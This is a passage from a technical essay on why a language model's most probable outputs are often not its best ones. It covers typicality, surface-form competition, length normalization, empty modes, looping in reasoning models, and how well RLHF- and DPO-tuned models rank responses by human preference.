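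Information theorists describe the sequences that do come up as the *typical set*. A sequence's information content is minus the logarithm of its probability, and the *entropy* $H$ is the average information content, here 0.971 bits per toss. The typical set contains every sequence $x$ of $N$ tosses whose information content per toss is close to that average:

$$\left| -\tfrac{1}{N}\log_2 p(x) - H \right| < \varepsilon$$

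With an $\varepsilon$ of 0.05 and 100 tosses, the set contains the sequences with 52 to 68 heads. About 92% of runs fall in the set, and the share approaches 100% as the number of tosses grows. The all-heads sequence is outside the set because it has only 0.737 bits per toss.

Meister, Wiher and colleagues (2022), in *On the probability–quality paradox in language generation*, use the same coin to explain why people shouldn't expect good text to be the most probable. They note that the standard theory doesn't strictly cover language models, because it requires an endless process whose statistics stay stable. Mudireddy, Bell and Mudumbai (2024), in *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers*, prove a version that does cover them. In a long text sampled from a model, the average information content per token is almost always close to the average entropy of the model's next-token probabilities over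 that text. They also show that such texts make up a vanishingly small share of all grammatical strings.

However, a typical text can still be bad. The theorem compares a text's information content with the entropies along its own path, so a text stuck in a loop can count as typical. Each next token in the loop is nearly certain, so the information content and the entropy are both close to zero.

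The most probable text can also be better than typical text. Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, imagine a model trained on good 100-word stories in which each word has a one-in-ten chance of being misspelled. A sampled story has ten errors on average, and only about 1 in 38,000 has none. (The paper gives the chance of no errors as 10⁻¹⁰⁰, which is the chance that every word is misspelled.) But the most probable story has no errors, because the correct spelling of each word is more likely than a misspelling. Meister and colleagues' proposal that text seems most human when its information content is near the entropy is therefore a claim about people and language, and testing it requires human ratings.

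A model could meet the ranking ideal by ordering every response correctly, and its users would still almost never see the best one. More accurate training doesn't change this while the model spreads its probability over many responses, but concentrating that probability on fewer responses does. If the coin lands heads 99.9% of the time, all heads comes up in 90% of runs. Similarly, a language model that puts nearly all its probability on one token at each step will usually produce its most probable response, but it will produce little else.

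Typicality also constrains tuned models. The best model under RLHF satisfies $\log \pi^* = \log \pi_{\text{ref}} + r/\beta - \log Z$, and the average of the left side over a large collection of responses sampled from that model is almost always close to a constant. Tan, Valvoda and colleagues (2024), in *A Probability–Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models*, point out that the averages of $\log \pi_{\text{ref}}$ and $r/\beta$ must then trade off. When they generated text from a tuned 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model with various sampling methods and temperatures, collections with higher average reward had lower average log-probability under the reference model, with a correlation of −0.93. Among individual responses, the rank correlation was positive, at 0.38. The sampling settings probably caused most of the difference between collections, since neither average varies much between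 large samples from a single setting. Still, the reversal shows that a correlation across collections can be a poor guide to how well probability ranks individual responses.

### One answer, many wordings

Suppose a model can give a good answer in 50 wordings, each with probability 1%, and a poor answer in one wording with probability 10%. Sampling produces the good answer half the time and the poor one a tenth of the time. But each wording of the good answer is less probable than the poor answer, so a program that searches for the most probable string will return the poor one.

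Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) named this problem in *Surface Form Competition*. One of their examples is a multiple-choice question about what a person who wants to submerge himself in water should use. The right option is "whirlpool bath", but a language model gives much of its probability to "bathtub", which isn't on the list. In another example, GPT-3 correctly ranked "USA" above "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America, but when the researchers replaced "USA" with "U.S. of A.", it ranked "Canada" higher.

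Their remedy is to divide an answer's probability after the question by its probability after a neutral prompt, such as "the answer is:". A rare phrase has a low probability in both cases, so the division largely cancels the effect of its rarity. For the largest GPT-3 model, this raised accuracy on one set of science questions from 33% to 58%, but lowered it on another from 74% to 63%. The second set contained many stock answers, and a phrase's ordinary probability was a useful clue there.

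DPO's implicit reward contains a similar correction. It divides the trained model's probability for a response by the reference model's probability, which is also split among the wordings. In a perfectly trained model, 50 wordings that people like equally would have the same implicit reward, even if some were far more probable than others.

A more direct solution is to rank meanings instead of strings. Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, define the probability of a meaning as the sum over all the strings that express it:

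$$P(G \mid x) = \sum_{z \in G} \pi(z \mid x)$$

The good answer in the example then wins by 50% to 10%. In practice, however, nobody can list every string in $G$. Researchers can sample responses and group those that mean the same thing, but the estimates are noisy.

We don't always need to list every wording to know that competition between them didn't change the winner. If "whirlpool bath" has probability 0.55 and "puddle" has 0.35, all other strings share the remaining 0.10. Even if every one of them meant "puddle", its total would be only 0.45, and "whirlpool bath" would still win.

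Removing the competition doesn't guarantee better answers. Wiegreffe and colleagues removed it by including the options in the prompt, which can raise their combined probability to nearly 100%. Accuracy improved for FLAN-T5, a model trained to follow instructions, but fell for some models trained only to predict text. Those models apparently handled the new question format poorly or had been wrong about the answer.

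*Is MAP Decoding All You Need?* (2020) found that a translation model's most likely outputs hold so little probability that the top one is essentially arbitrary. It recommends rules that use the whole distribution. One of these, *minimum Bayes risk*, picks the candidate most similar on average to the model's other samples. Paraphrases then raise each other's scores instead of splitting the probability, and the rule doesn't require sharp boundaries between meanings.

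Ranking meanings preserves the ideal for short factual answers, at least in principle. It works less well when people are also judging the wording. In the nosebleed example, responses B and C give the same advice, but the public preferred C and the nurse preferred B. If a program combined B and C into one meaning, its ranking couldn't reflect either preference. Summing over wordings also doesn't remove the reference model's influence, because a meaning that was rare before tuning still starts at a disadvantage.

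Better prediction would still divide probability among wordings, because people phrase the same idea in different ways. Preference training could in principle restore the ranking of strings by pushing the poor answer below 1%. But this gets harder as the number of good wordings grows. If a trillion good wordings share nearly all the probability equally, a poor answer must have a probability below one in a trillion to rank below them.

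### Length

Length alone can make a good answer much less probable than a shorter one, as in the earlier example of a 20-nat deficit. If the longer answer has 100 extra tokens, each with a probability of 0.8, its log-probability is about 22 nats lower. Under the RLHF formula with a beta of 0.1, about 90% of people would have to prefer the longer answer for the two to be equally probable.

Some of this loss in log-probability may be a modelling error. Holtzman and colleagues mention evidence that language models give slightly too much probability to irrelevant tokens at each step, and those small losses accumulate. Better training could reduce them. The rest of the loss reflects real choices about what to write next, so even a perfect predictor would incur it. Tuning can reduce it by making the model more certain, but as with the coin, this also reduces variety. At a probability of 0.98 per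 token, 100 tokens lose only 2 nats.

The usual fix is *length normalization*, which scores a response by its average log-probability per token. Holtzman and colleagues suggest that this helps partly because dividing by length may be similar to dividing by the response's probability after a neutral prompt. Common tokenizers produce tokens of roughly equal frequency, so the number of tokens in a string is a rough guide to how improbable it would be without any context.

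Normalized scores are no longer the probabilities with which a program samples responses. Earlier, the replies "Paris." and "The capital of France is Paris." had normalized scores of −0.44 and −0.20. These correspond to average token probabilities of 0.65 and 0.82, which add up to more than one. There is also no simple way to rescale these averages into probabilities. If every token always has at least some minimum probability, each of the infinitely many possible strings has an average of at least that minimum, so the total is infinite. A cap on length makes the total finite, but then nearly all the weight goes to the longest strings, because there are so many of them. Normalizing the scores can therefore improve a developer's ranking without changing what users see, since the model still produces "Paris." more often than the full sentence when sampled.

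Temperature can cause a subtler mismatch, because the program rescales the probabilities separately at each token. Suppose a reply starts with "Yes" or "No", each with probability 0.5. After "Yes", one continuation has probability 0.5 and ten others have 0.05 each. After "No", two continuations have probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. The most probable complete reply starts with "No" and has probability 0.30, compared with 0.25 for the most probable reply starting with "Yes". At a temperature of 0.5, the leading continuation rises to 0.91 after "Yes" but only to 0.69 after "No", so the reply starting with "Yes" now leads by 0.45 to 0.35. Tan and colleagues describe this general problem and a way to correct it by accepting or rejecting samples. In their experiments, the correction accepted more than 95% of the samples, so the distortion was apparently small.

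### Worthless strings outnumber good ones

In its purest form, the ranking ideal would make a response's probability depend only on a score for how good it is. This fails badly if the scores have a limited range.

A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ strings of 100 tokens. Suppose 10¹⁰⁰ of them are good answers to some prompt and have a score $r$ of 1, and the rest are worthless and score 0. Let each string's probability be proportional to $\exp(r/\beta)$, with $\beta = 0.1$. Each good string is then e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as probable as each worthless one. But the good strings have a total weight of about 10¹⁰⁴ and the worthless ones about 10⁴⁷⁰, so the model would write a good answer less than once in 10³⁶⁵ attempts.

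Even so, this model ranks every good response above every worthless one, and a program that could search for its most probable string would find a good answer.

Lowering beta to about 0.0012 would give the good strings half of the probability. However, a beta that small brings back the problem with near-ties, because a response that scored 0.99 would be about 5,000 times less probable than one that scored 1. More training can't solve this, because the model in the example already matches its target perfectly.

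Scores with no lower limit could avoid this problem, because gibberish could then have a hugely negative score. The ideal model in *Beyond RLHF* depends on such scores. With a gamma of 0.1, the chance that someone prefers a given piece of gibberish to a good answer would have to be below about one in 10³⁷. People may well dislike gibberish that much, but no set of preference labels could confirm it.

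A reference model solves the problem more practically. Suppose it gives the good strings a combined probability of 1% and everything else 99%. With the same scores and a beta of 0.1, the weights become 0.01 × 22,000 = 220 and 0.99, so the tuned model writes a good answer more than 99% of the time. The number of worthless strings no longer matters, because the reference model limits their combined probability. In Tan and colleagues' setup, this gives a usable distribution if no reward is above $B$, because the reference probabilities sum to one and so the total $Z$ can't exceed $\exp(B/\beta)$, however many strings there are.

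The reference model therefore keeps sampled text readable, but it also brings back its own ranking of responses, which may disagree with people's preferences. Developers can avoid that by considering only a short list of acceptable responses, which a person or a model has to write first. In the four-response nosebleed example, probabilities could depend on scores alone without allowing any gibberish.

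### Can a perfect model have a bad mode?

Yoshida and colleagues argue that a model's most probable response can be empty or repetitive even when the model has learned its training distribution perfectly.

Suppose there are $N$ equally likely good responses to a prompt, and a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the training examples contain one of $M$ bad responses instead. A good response has probability $(1-\varepsilon)/N$ and a bad one has $\varepsilon/M$. The bad response is more probable whenever

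$$\varepsilon > \frac{1}{1 + N/M}$$

With 20 good translations of a short sentence and 10 bad outputs, noise has to exceed a third of the data for the most probable output to be bad. But a scientific paper may have 2¹⁰⁰ good abstracts, which lowers the threshold to about 7.9 × 10⁻³⁰. If one training example in a trillion were bad, a perfect model's most probable output would be bad too, although sampling would produce a bad output only once in a trillion times. The paper calls this *low-entropy* noise because the same few bad outputs repeat, while the good ones are spread over many strings.

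To examine the modes of real models, they used an exact search that abandons a partial response once its probability falls below that of the most probable complete response found so far. A Chinese-to-English translation model's most probable output was empty for 57.7% of its inputs. They also searched for the modes of LLaMA, a 7-billion-parameter base model, and of two versions that other developers had tuned on example answers, using 1,000 instructions.

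| Model | Instructions with an empty mode | Average probability of an empty response |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 70.7% | about 1 in 9,000 |
| Alpaca | 16% | about 1 in 56,000 |
| Guanaco | 7.7% | about 1 in 400,000 |

The averages are geometric means. Even LLaMA rarely gives an empty response when sampled, although the empty response is usually its most probable string. Tuning reduced the problem, but Alpaca and Guanaco learned from examples rather than from preference pairs, so their results don't show how much preference training would help.

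Two patterns fit the noise explanation. Open-ended instructions were more likely to have empty modes, while most of LLaMA's non-empty modes were answers to factual questions with one right answer. In the translation model, longer inputs had empty modes more often, even though the probability of an empty output fell as inputs got longer, so the probability of each good translation must have fallen faster. But a story-writing model gave empty endings a probability of about 4 or 5 in 10,000, and the researchers attribute this to model error because the model's training data were much cleaner. The researchers show that bad modes can occur without model error, but not how much error contributes in practice.

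Length normalization doesn't help with all such outputs. When a translation system sometimes copies its input, the copy is roughly the right length, so it gains no advantage from being short. For long enough inputs, the copy can still be more probable than any real translation.

Yoshida and colleagues propose searching for the most probable response that has some desired property, such as a particular length. This excludes responses without the property and leaves the relative probabilities of the rest unchanged. For a headline about a bombing in Thailand, the translation model's mode (its most probable output) was empty, with a probability of about 1 in 2,700. The most probable 12-token translation was "The bombing of the Thai tourist zone killed four people", at about 1 in 15,000. Other modes of a fixed length were also mostly fluent and relevant, provided the length left room for a full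 sentence. Exact search was too slow beyond 12 tokens, so these results cover only short texts.

For LLaMA, whose bad modes also included repeated prompts, the researchers trained a classifier to predict from a partial response whether the finished one would be good. They used it to guide a beam search. Human raters preferred the guided responses 55.0% of the time and the ordinary beam search responses 30.5%; the rest were ties. This is good evidence that an untuned model's high-probability responses include useful ones, but weaker evidence that a little noise was the mode's only problem, because the classifier learned what counts as good from a reward model, with a threshold that rejected 82% of the training responses. The researchers acknowledge that this filter may remove more than degenerate text.

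The guided search looks for the response with the highest value of

$$\log \pi(y \mid x) + \log P(\text{good} \mid x, y)$$

The best model under RLHF has the same form, with $r/\beta$ in place of the second term. In both cases, a separate model is trained to score quality, and the language model's own probabilities still help determine which good response ranks first.

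## Experiments that rate text across the range of probability

We know from theory that a model's most probable text can be bad, but not how often this happens or how good slightly less probable text is. To find out, researchers have collected texts with a wide range of probabilities and compared those probabilities with some measure of quality. The studies from before 2025 are mainly of historical interest because they used models that are small by current standards, and the earliest ones used models without any preference training.

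### Machine translation, 2019 and 2020

In *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, Stahlberg and Byrne measured how translations change as a program searches harder for the most probable one. They scored German translations of 2,169 English news sentences with BLEU, which measures word overlap with a human translation, but nobody rated the translations directly.

| Search method | BLEU | Missed the most probable translation | Empty output |
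|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy search | 29.3 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam search with ten partial translations | 30.3 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact search | 2.1 | 0% | 51.8% |

Beam search found the most probable translation more often than greedy search and scored a point higher. Exact search always found it but scored far lower. For sentences longer than 40 tokens, the most probable translation was almost always empty. A larger model did better, but its most probable translation was still empty for 25.8% of sentences.

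Much of the drop in exact search's score came from the length of its translations. On the half of the sentences that they could process in reasonable time, Stahlberg and Byrne required exact search to match the length of beam search's translation, and both methods then scored 37.0. When exact search had to match the length of the human translation instead, it scored 37.9. So among translations of a given length, the most probable one was about as good as the one beam search found. Length normalization helped less, raising exact search from 27.2 to 36.4 on these sentences, which is still below beam search.

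Eikema and Aziz objected to judging a model by an output it almost never produces. For *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, they drew 1,000 samples per sentence from models that translated between English and German, Nepali or Sinhala. Depending on the language pair, between 3% and 33% of test sentences had at least one empty translation among their samples, and usually only one. On the Nepali and Sinhala test sets, the distinct translations among a sentence's 1,000 samples together accounted for less than 1% of the model's probability on average.

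However, a random sample was usually worse than the more probable output from beam search. Across all six translation directions, single samples averaged 22.4 on METEOR, another measure of overlap with a human translation, compared with 28.6 for beam search. Minimum Bayes risk, which picks the sample most similar to the others, scored 28.8 using 30 samples. In these systems, quality seems to have risen with probability over much of the range, then fallen sharply at the very top.

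### Open-ended writing, 2019 to 2022

There are far more acceptable ways to continue a story or an article than to translate a sentence. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) used GPT-2 Large, a base model with 762 million parameters, to continue the openings of web pages, and compared 5,000 passages of up to 200 tokens with the human originals. *Perplexity* in the table is one divided by the geometric mean of the token probabilities, so more probable text has lower perplexity.

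| Text | Perplexity | Share with repetition |
|---|---|---|
| Human writing | 12.38 | 0.28% |
| Greedy search | 1.50 | 73.66% |
| Beam search | 1.48 | 28.94% |
| Sampling at temperature 1 | 22.73 | 0.22% |
| Nucleus sampling | 13.13 | 0.36% |

These figures correspond to an average token probability of about 0.08 for human writing and 0.67 for greedy search. Text from greedy and beam search was far more probable than human writing, and much of it got stuck repeating a phrase. Plain sampling picked too many improbable tokens, so its text became incoherent. *Nucleus sampling*, which the researchers proposed, draws each token from the smallest group whose probabilities add up to a threshold, here 95%. Its text came close to human writing on both measures.

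Loops form because repetition reinforces itself. Holtzman and colleagues found that the vast majority of phrases they tried became more probable with each repetition. But a passage's probability alone doesn't determine whether it loops. Greedy search produced repetitive text two and a half times as often as beam search, even though their text had nearly equal perplexity.

The researchers conjecture that human writing is not the most probable text because people avoid stating the obvious. They draw here on an observation by the philosopher Paul Grice. If they are right, larger models trained in the same way wouldn't close the gap.

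Garces Arias, Sapargali and colleagues (2026), in *The Truncation Blind Spot*, ran 5,261 human-written texts through language models that mostly date from 2023 and 2024. Common sampling settings would have excluded between 8% and 18% of the tokens people chose as too improbable. This confirms that people often pick improbable words, but it is weak evidence that the models predict people badly. A program that samples only from the tokens that make up the top 90% of the probability should exclude up to 10% of human choices even if the model predicts people perfectly. The study also found that settings which made machine text hard to distinguish from human text often made it incoherent, so using improbable words doesn't by itself improve text.

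Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2021), in *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation*, collected human ratings over nearly the whole range of probability. For a given opening, they had GPT-2 write 100 continuations, with log-probabilities from roughly −225 to −25. Crowdworkers rated the continuations on a five-point scale from "Terrible" to "High Quality". Ratings generally rose with probability, then fell for the most probable continuations. The researchers called this fall the *likelihood trap*. The continuations were all the same length, so length can't explain the fall.

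The exact turning point is uncertain. Fewer than 150 of the 550 crowdworkers passed a screening test, and even those who passed often disagreed about how to label a continuation. Each point on the published curve averages five continuations.

A larger comparison by Zhang and colleagues supports the rising part of the curve. Crowdworkers judged nearly 10,000 continuations generated from 48 openings with 15 different settings. Plain sampling received the lowest ratings. Settings that favoured probable tokens could improve the ratings, but made the text less varied. Zhang and colleagues attribute the low ratings of plain sampling to training, which penalizes a model heavily for giving good text a low probability but does much less to stop it from giving some bad text a high one.

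For the ranking ideal, the shape of this curve matters more than the overall correlation, because a model could order most pairs of texts correctly and still give a terrible text the highest probability. The ranking fails among the most probable texts, and a program that searches for the most probable text will choose from those.

Meister and colleagues proposed that text seems most human when its information content is near the entropy of human language, and they tried to use this to predict where quality peaks. Nobody can measure that entropy directly, so they estimated it from 100 samples of a model's output for each prompt.

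They tested this with two models, GPT-2 trained to write stories and BART trained to summarize news. Five people rated each of more than 3,000 texts, which came from several kinds of search and sampling. They judged stories on fluency and naturalness, and summaries on quality and accuracy. For stories, the human-written texts and the best machine-written ones clustered around the model's entropy, while the worst machine-written ones tended to be much too probable. Texts within one standard deviation of the entropy had significantly higher ratings than those outside it, and the pattern remained after dividing by length.

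These results support the idea that ratings peak in the middle of the probability range, but they don't show why. The most probable texts likely came mostly from greedy and beam search, which often produce repetition. Raters may have disliked the repetition rather than the low information content.

### A trade-off in a tuned model, 2024

Tan and colleagues studied models that had learned from human preferences, unlike GPT-2, BART and the translation systems. They proved a trade-off between average reward and average log-probability under the reference model, which is the model before tuning.

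Take $N$ independent responses $y_1, \dots, y_N$ from the best model under RLHF, $\pi^*$. For simplicity, suppose they all answer one prompt. Then for any margin $\varepsilon$,

$$P\left(\left|\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i) + \frac{1}{\beta N}\sum_{i} r(y_i) - C\right| < \varepsilon\right) \;\ge\; 1 - \frac{V}{N\varepsilon^2}$$

Here $C$ is a constant, equal to $\log Z$ minus the entropy of $\pi^*$, and $V$ is the variance of $\log \pi^*$ across responses.

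The two averages add up to the average of $\log \pi^*$ plus a constant, by the formula for the best model. The bound on the right follows from Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often an average can be far from its expected value.

If $\log \pi^*$ has a standard deviation of 50 nats, the sum of the two averages over 200,000 responses falls within 1 nat of $C$ at least 98.75% of the time. With a beta of 0.1, a collection whose average reward is 0.5 higher must have an average reference log-probability 5 nats lower, give or take that margin.

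Large random samples from one model barely differ in average reward, so the researchers had to create collections that differed more. In a toy experiment, they resampled 1,000 artificial strings into collections covering ten bands of average reference log-probability. Among collections typical of the tuned model, average reward and average log-probability correlated at −0.92. Across individual strings, the rank correlation between reward and log-probability was +0.43, because the researchers had set up the toy model to make it positive.

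These figures are close to the −0.93 and +0.38 from the Llama 2 experiment described earlier. That experiment used 1,000 prompts and 25 combinations of temperature and sampling method, with two responses to each prompt per combination. Higher temperatures produced collections with lower average reference log-probability and higher average reward. The proposition covers only unadjusted samples from the best model, so this pattern doesn't test it directly.

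The reversal between individual responses and collections is an example of *Simpson's paradox*, in which a relationship within groups reverses when we compare the groups' averages. For example, pupils who study more may get higher marks than their classmates, while the class that studies most gets the lowest average because it takes the hardest exam.

A tuned model's own probabilities can follow preference despite the trade-off. In the nosebleed example with a beta of 0.1, the tuned model gives answers C, B and A probabilities of 70%, 24% and 6%, which matches their order of popularity. The reference model gave the same three answers 5%, 30% and 50%, so reward rises here as the reference probability falls.

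### When raters prefer probable text

Other evidence suggests that people's preferences partly follow a base model's probabilities. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, tested this on HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated each response separately for correctness and helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with the same correctness rating, and checked whether the response with the higher per-token probability under a base model tended to be rated more helpful.

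They describe the reward as a sum of true quality and what they call *typicality bias*, plus noise that depends only on the prompt:

$$r = q + \alpha\, t + \epsilon$$

Here $q$ is the response's true quality, $t$ is the logarithm of its probability under the base model, and $\epsilon$ is the noise. If raters don't care how typical a text is, $\alpha$ is zero. The estimate of $\alpha$ was 0.57 with probabilities from Llama 3.1 405B Base and 0.65 with probabilities from GLM 4.5 Base, each with a margin of error of 0.07. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a response that scores one unit higher on the typicality measure would be preferred about 64% of the time by the first estimate and 66% by the second, all else being equal.

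This is compatible with the likelihood trap. HelpSteer contains ordinary answers to requests, while the trap concerns the most probable strings a search can find. People may like familiar phrasing within the ordinary range and still dislike text so predictable that it repeats itself.

The word "bias" is justified only if correctness captures everything that makes a response good. Zhang and colleagues cite psychological research showing that people prefer familiar and easily processed material, and often take it to be truer. But text that is easy to process may also be clearer, and clarity is a merit in an answer. Matching the pairs on correctness doesn't show whether raters prefer a response because it is familiar and easy to process or because it is clearer.

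Putting this reward into the formula for the best model under RLHF gives

$$\pi^* \;\propto\; e^{q/\beta}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}^{\,\gamma}$$

The exponent $\gamma$ is $1 + \alpha/\beta$. Without typicality bias it equals 1, so two equally good jokes keep the odds they had in the reference model. Typicality bias makes the odds more extreme. If $\gamma$ is 2, a joke that starts out ten times as probable as the other ends up a hundred times as probable.

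The size of this effect is less clear than the formula suggests. The researchers estimated $\alpha$ from log-probabilities per token, but the formula uses the log-probability of the whole response. If the estimate of 0.57 is in nats per token, the formula needs an $\alpha$ of 0.0057 for two responses of 100 tokens each. With a beta of 0.1, $\gamma$ is then only 1.06, and odds of 10 to 1 become about 11 to 1. With a beta of 0.001, $\gamma$ is 6.7, and the odds become about 5 million to 1. Typicality bias could therefore account for much of the loss of variety under a very weak penalty, but little of it under a stronger one.

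Raters slightly prefer the more typical joke, so a model that gives it a higher probability also meets the ranking ideal. If they prefer it only because it is familiar, following their preference perfectly makes the model less varied without making its jokes any better.

To remedy this, the researchers propose changing the prompt, a method they call *verbalized sampling*. The user asks for five jokes with their probabilities instead of one joke. A model's most probable reply to a request for one joke is a stereotypical joke, but when it is asked for a distribution, the most probable reply should be a varied list. In creative writing, the method increased a computed measure of variety by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1. People also rated pairs of outputs from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

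| Task | One response per request | List of five | List of five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

Asking for a list produced nearly all of the improvement for jokes, while asking for probabilities produced most of it for poems and stories. The method can lower quality somewhat, especially in smaller models, although more elaborate versions of the prompt avoided this in larger ones.

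The researchers also followed one 70-billion-parameter model through its training. On poems, the base model scored 45.4% for variety. With ordinary prompts, the score fell to 20.8% after training on example answers and to 10.8% after DPO, but with verbalized sampling it stayed around 30%. The tuned model could still produce much of the base model's variety, but its probabilities for single replies to an ordinary prompt no longer reflected it.

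The probabilities a model writes in its answer are separate from the response probabilities that determine what it produces. When the researchers asked Claude 4 Sonnet to name US states with a probability for each, the probabilities it wrote, averaged over ten trials, were close to how often each state appears in a large collection of training text. When asked directly for a state, the model mostly named the same few, such as California and Texas.

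### Repetition in newer models

Some tuned chat models now produce few loops even under greedy search, but loops have returned in *reasoning models*, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested several open models on problems from AIME, a high-school mathematics contest. It counted a response as looping if the same run of 30 words or word pieces appeared at least 20 times.

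All the reasoning models in the study looped at low temperature. Under greedy search, the smallest model in one family (1.5 billion parameters) looped in 76% of its responses, and the 32-billion-parameter version looped in 37%. Another small model looped in 30% of responses, although the larger model whose answers it had learned to imitate looped in only 4%. This small model looped more often on harder problems, with a rate of 51% on the hardest and 13% on the easiest. Raising the temperature removed most of the looping.

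If the small model had learned its teacher's probabilities perfectly, it would loop no more than the teacher does. Pipis and colleagues therefore attribute the extra looping to errors in learning, and they built a path-finding puzzle to show how such errors can cause loops. At a junction with five branches, the training examples take the correct branch 70% of the time and return to the start 30% of the time. A model that can't identify the correct branch spreads the 70% evenly, giving each branch 14%. Returning to the start is then the most probable move, so greedy search keeps choosing it. A small model they trained on the puzzle solved only 5.5% of the puzzles under greedy search, while picking a branch at random would have solved 20%.

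This resembles how a good answer loses probability because its probability is split among many wordings. Here, though, a better model would fix the problem, because a perfect learner would put 70% on the correct branch.

Even small errors in the probabilities can matter. In a second version of the puzzle, each of the five branches was equally likely in the training examples, so a wrong choice meant going back and trying again. The trained model's probabilities were nearly equal but slightly higher for the same branches at each visit. Greedy search kept returning to those branches and solved 44% of the puzzles, while sampling solved about 99%.

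Lowering the temperature hides some of these errors without correcting them. In a variant of the first puzzle whose examples included some wrong turns, the trained model took an average of 67 steps at temperature 1, compared with 25 for a perfect learner. The real small models also wrote longer chains of reasoning than their teachers at high temperature.

Greedy search can miss the most probable complete response, so these loops don't show what the modes of reasoning models look like. They are also weak evidence about preference training, because many of the models had learned by imitating another model's reasoning. In the one family where the researchers could compare versions before and after some reinforcement learning, the looping rate hardly changed. Larger models looped less, so figures from open models of up to 32 billion parameters may overstate how often today's strongest systems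 loop.

Developers' instructions show that the problem also occurs outside experiments. In its documentation for Qwen3, a family of open-weight models released in 2025, Qwen tells users not to use greedy search when the model is reasoning, because it can cause endless repetition and worse results. Qwen recommends a temperature of 0.6 and nucleus sampling with a 95% threshold. In its *Gemini 3 Developer Guide*, Google strongly recommends a temperature of 1.0 and warns that lower values may cause loops or weaker performance, particularly on complex mathematics and reasoning. The guide notes that Google's earlier models often benefited from adjusting the temperature. According to *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026), providers usually suggest temperatures between 0.6 and 1.

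Sampling doesn't always prevent loops. In *Gemini 3 Flash Preview*, a post on Google's forum, a developer reported that 3% to 5% of requests ended in endless reasoning when the developer sent more than 100 at once. This is one user's account, and since the loops occurred under heavy traffic, the cause may be a technical fault. In *Inconsistent parameters recommendation*, PhilippeEiffel quotes the official settings for one Qwen3.6 model. For reasoning tasks in the mode without a separate thinking stage, they combine a temperature of 1.0 with a presence penalty of 1.5. The penalty lowers the probability of every token that has already appeared, so the program no longer samples from the model's own probabilities.

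## Experiments on whether tuned models rank by preference

Loops and empty translations come from the very top of the probability range, whereas the two responses in a preference pair are usually ordinary answers. A tuned model could therefore order most pairs correctly even if its most probable output were useless. Researchers test this by measuring ranking accuracy, using either each response's total log-probability (the raw figures below) or its average log-probability per token.

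### Ranking accuracy before and after tuning

Chen and colleagues did this for more than a dozen open models on six preference datasets, using samples of up to 1,000 examples. The largest models had about 7 billion parameters. Four models had been preference-trained with DPO or RLHF. The table compares each with its predecessor on AlpacaFarm, where four people judged every pair.

| Model | Raw accuracy, before | Raw accuracy, after | Per-token accuracy, before | Per-token accuracy, after |
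|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 42.1% | 40.2% | 53.0% | 53.4% |
| Tulu 2 7B | 41.9% | 42.1% | 53.2% | 53.4% |
| Zephyr 7B | 41.5% | 42.1% | 54.5% | 54.3% |
| Gemma 7B | 40.4% | 39.1% | 53.6% | 55.6% |

(A summary elsewhere in the paper gives Gemma's two tuned scores as 40% and 54%.)

DPO changed Tulu's and Zephyr's scores by at most 0.6 points compared with their earlier versions, which had already learned from example answers and lacked only the DPO stage. GPT-2, a much smaller model with no preference training, scored 40.2% and 50.2%.

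Raw accuracy was below half because people usually preferred the longer response. On Stanford Human Preferences, a collection of Reddit comments ranked by upvotes, the tuned models' raw accuracy was 23% to 24% on the test set, and their per-token accuracy was between 42% and 46%. On Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless conversations, raw accuracy was about 46% and per-token accuracy was between 50% and 53%.

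One dataset of synthetic answers was much easier. Three of the four tuned models ranked over 94% of its pairs correctly per token, but two of those three had also exceeded 94% before tuning, and the third had scored 93.6%. High ranking accuracy therefore does not prove that preference training worked. The per-token accuracy of the fourth model, Gemma, fell from 93.1% to 56.6% after tuning, although its raw accuracy hardly changed.

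The AlpacaFarm results are far below the ideal accuracies that Chen and colleagues calculated from the pairwise odds formula. The median ideal accuracies were at least 93% for raw probabilities. For per-token probabilities, they were 97% or 98% for three models and 73% for Gemma. Chen and colleagues call the difference between ideal and actual accuracy an "alignment gap" and put it at 19 to 59 percentage points.

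The size of that gap is doubtful. When all four raters agreed, the researchers entered a preference of 99.9%, but four raters would also agree on the better response 41% of the time if the true preference were 80%. The choice of figure matters because, at a beta of 0.1, a 99.9% preference adds 69 nats in favour of the preferred response, while an 80% preference adds only 14.

Second, some of the ideal figures are hard to reconcile with the formula. The largest beta tested was 10, at which even a 99.9% preference adds only 0.7 nats, so the order should stay close to the reference model's. Before DPO, Tulu and Zephyr ordered about 42% of pairs correctly, yet their lowest ideal accuracies are 91% and 90%. For both sets of figures to be right, the models before DPO would have to misorder nearly half of all pairs by less than 0.7 nats, which is implausible for full-length answers.

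The measured accuracies don't depend on this calculation, and neither does the evidence about what happens during training.

### Why DPO leaves most wrong orders in place

Chen and colleagues also trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B with DPO, three times each, on the Anthropic conversations. They sorted 1,000 training pairs by whether the reference model had ordered them correctly and tracked each group. In the Pythia run they describe in most detail, the loss kept falling, but by the time the model began to overfit, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that started in the wrong order. Most of the improvement came from widening the margin in pairs that were already in the right order. Because the model was training on these pairs, poor generalization to new text can't explain the failure.

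An exact threshold explains much of this. Let $c$ be the size of the reference model's error on a pair, meaning the log-probability of the worse response minus that of the better one. The tuned model orders the pair correctly if and only if

$$\text{DPO loss on the pair} \;\le\; -\log \sigma(\beta c)$$

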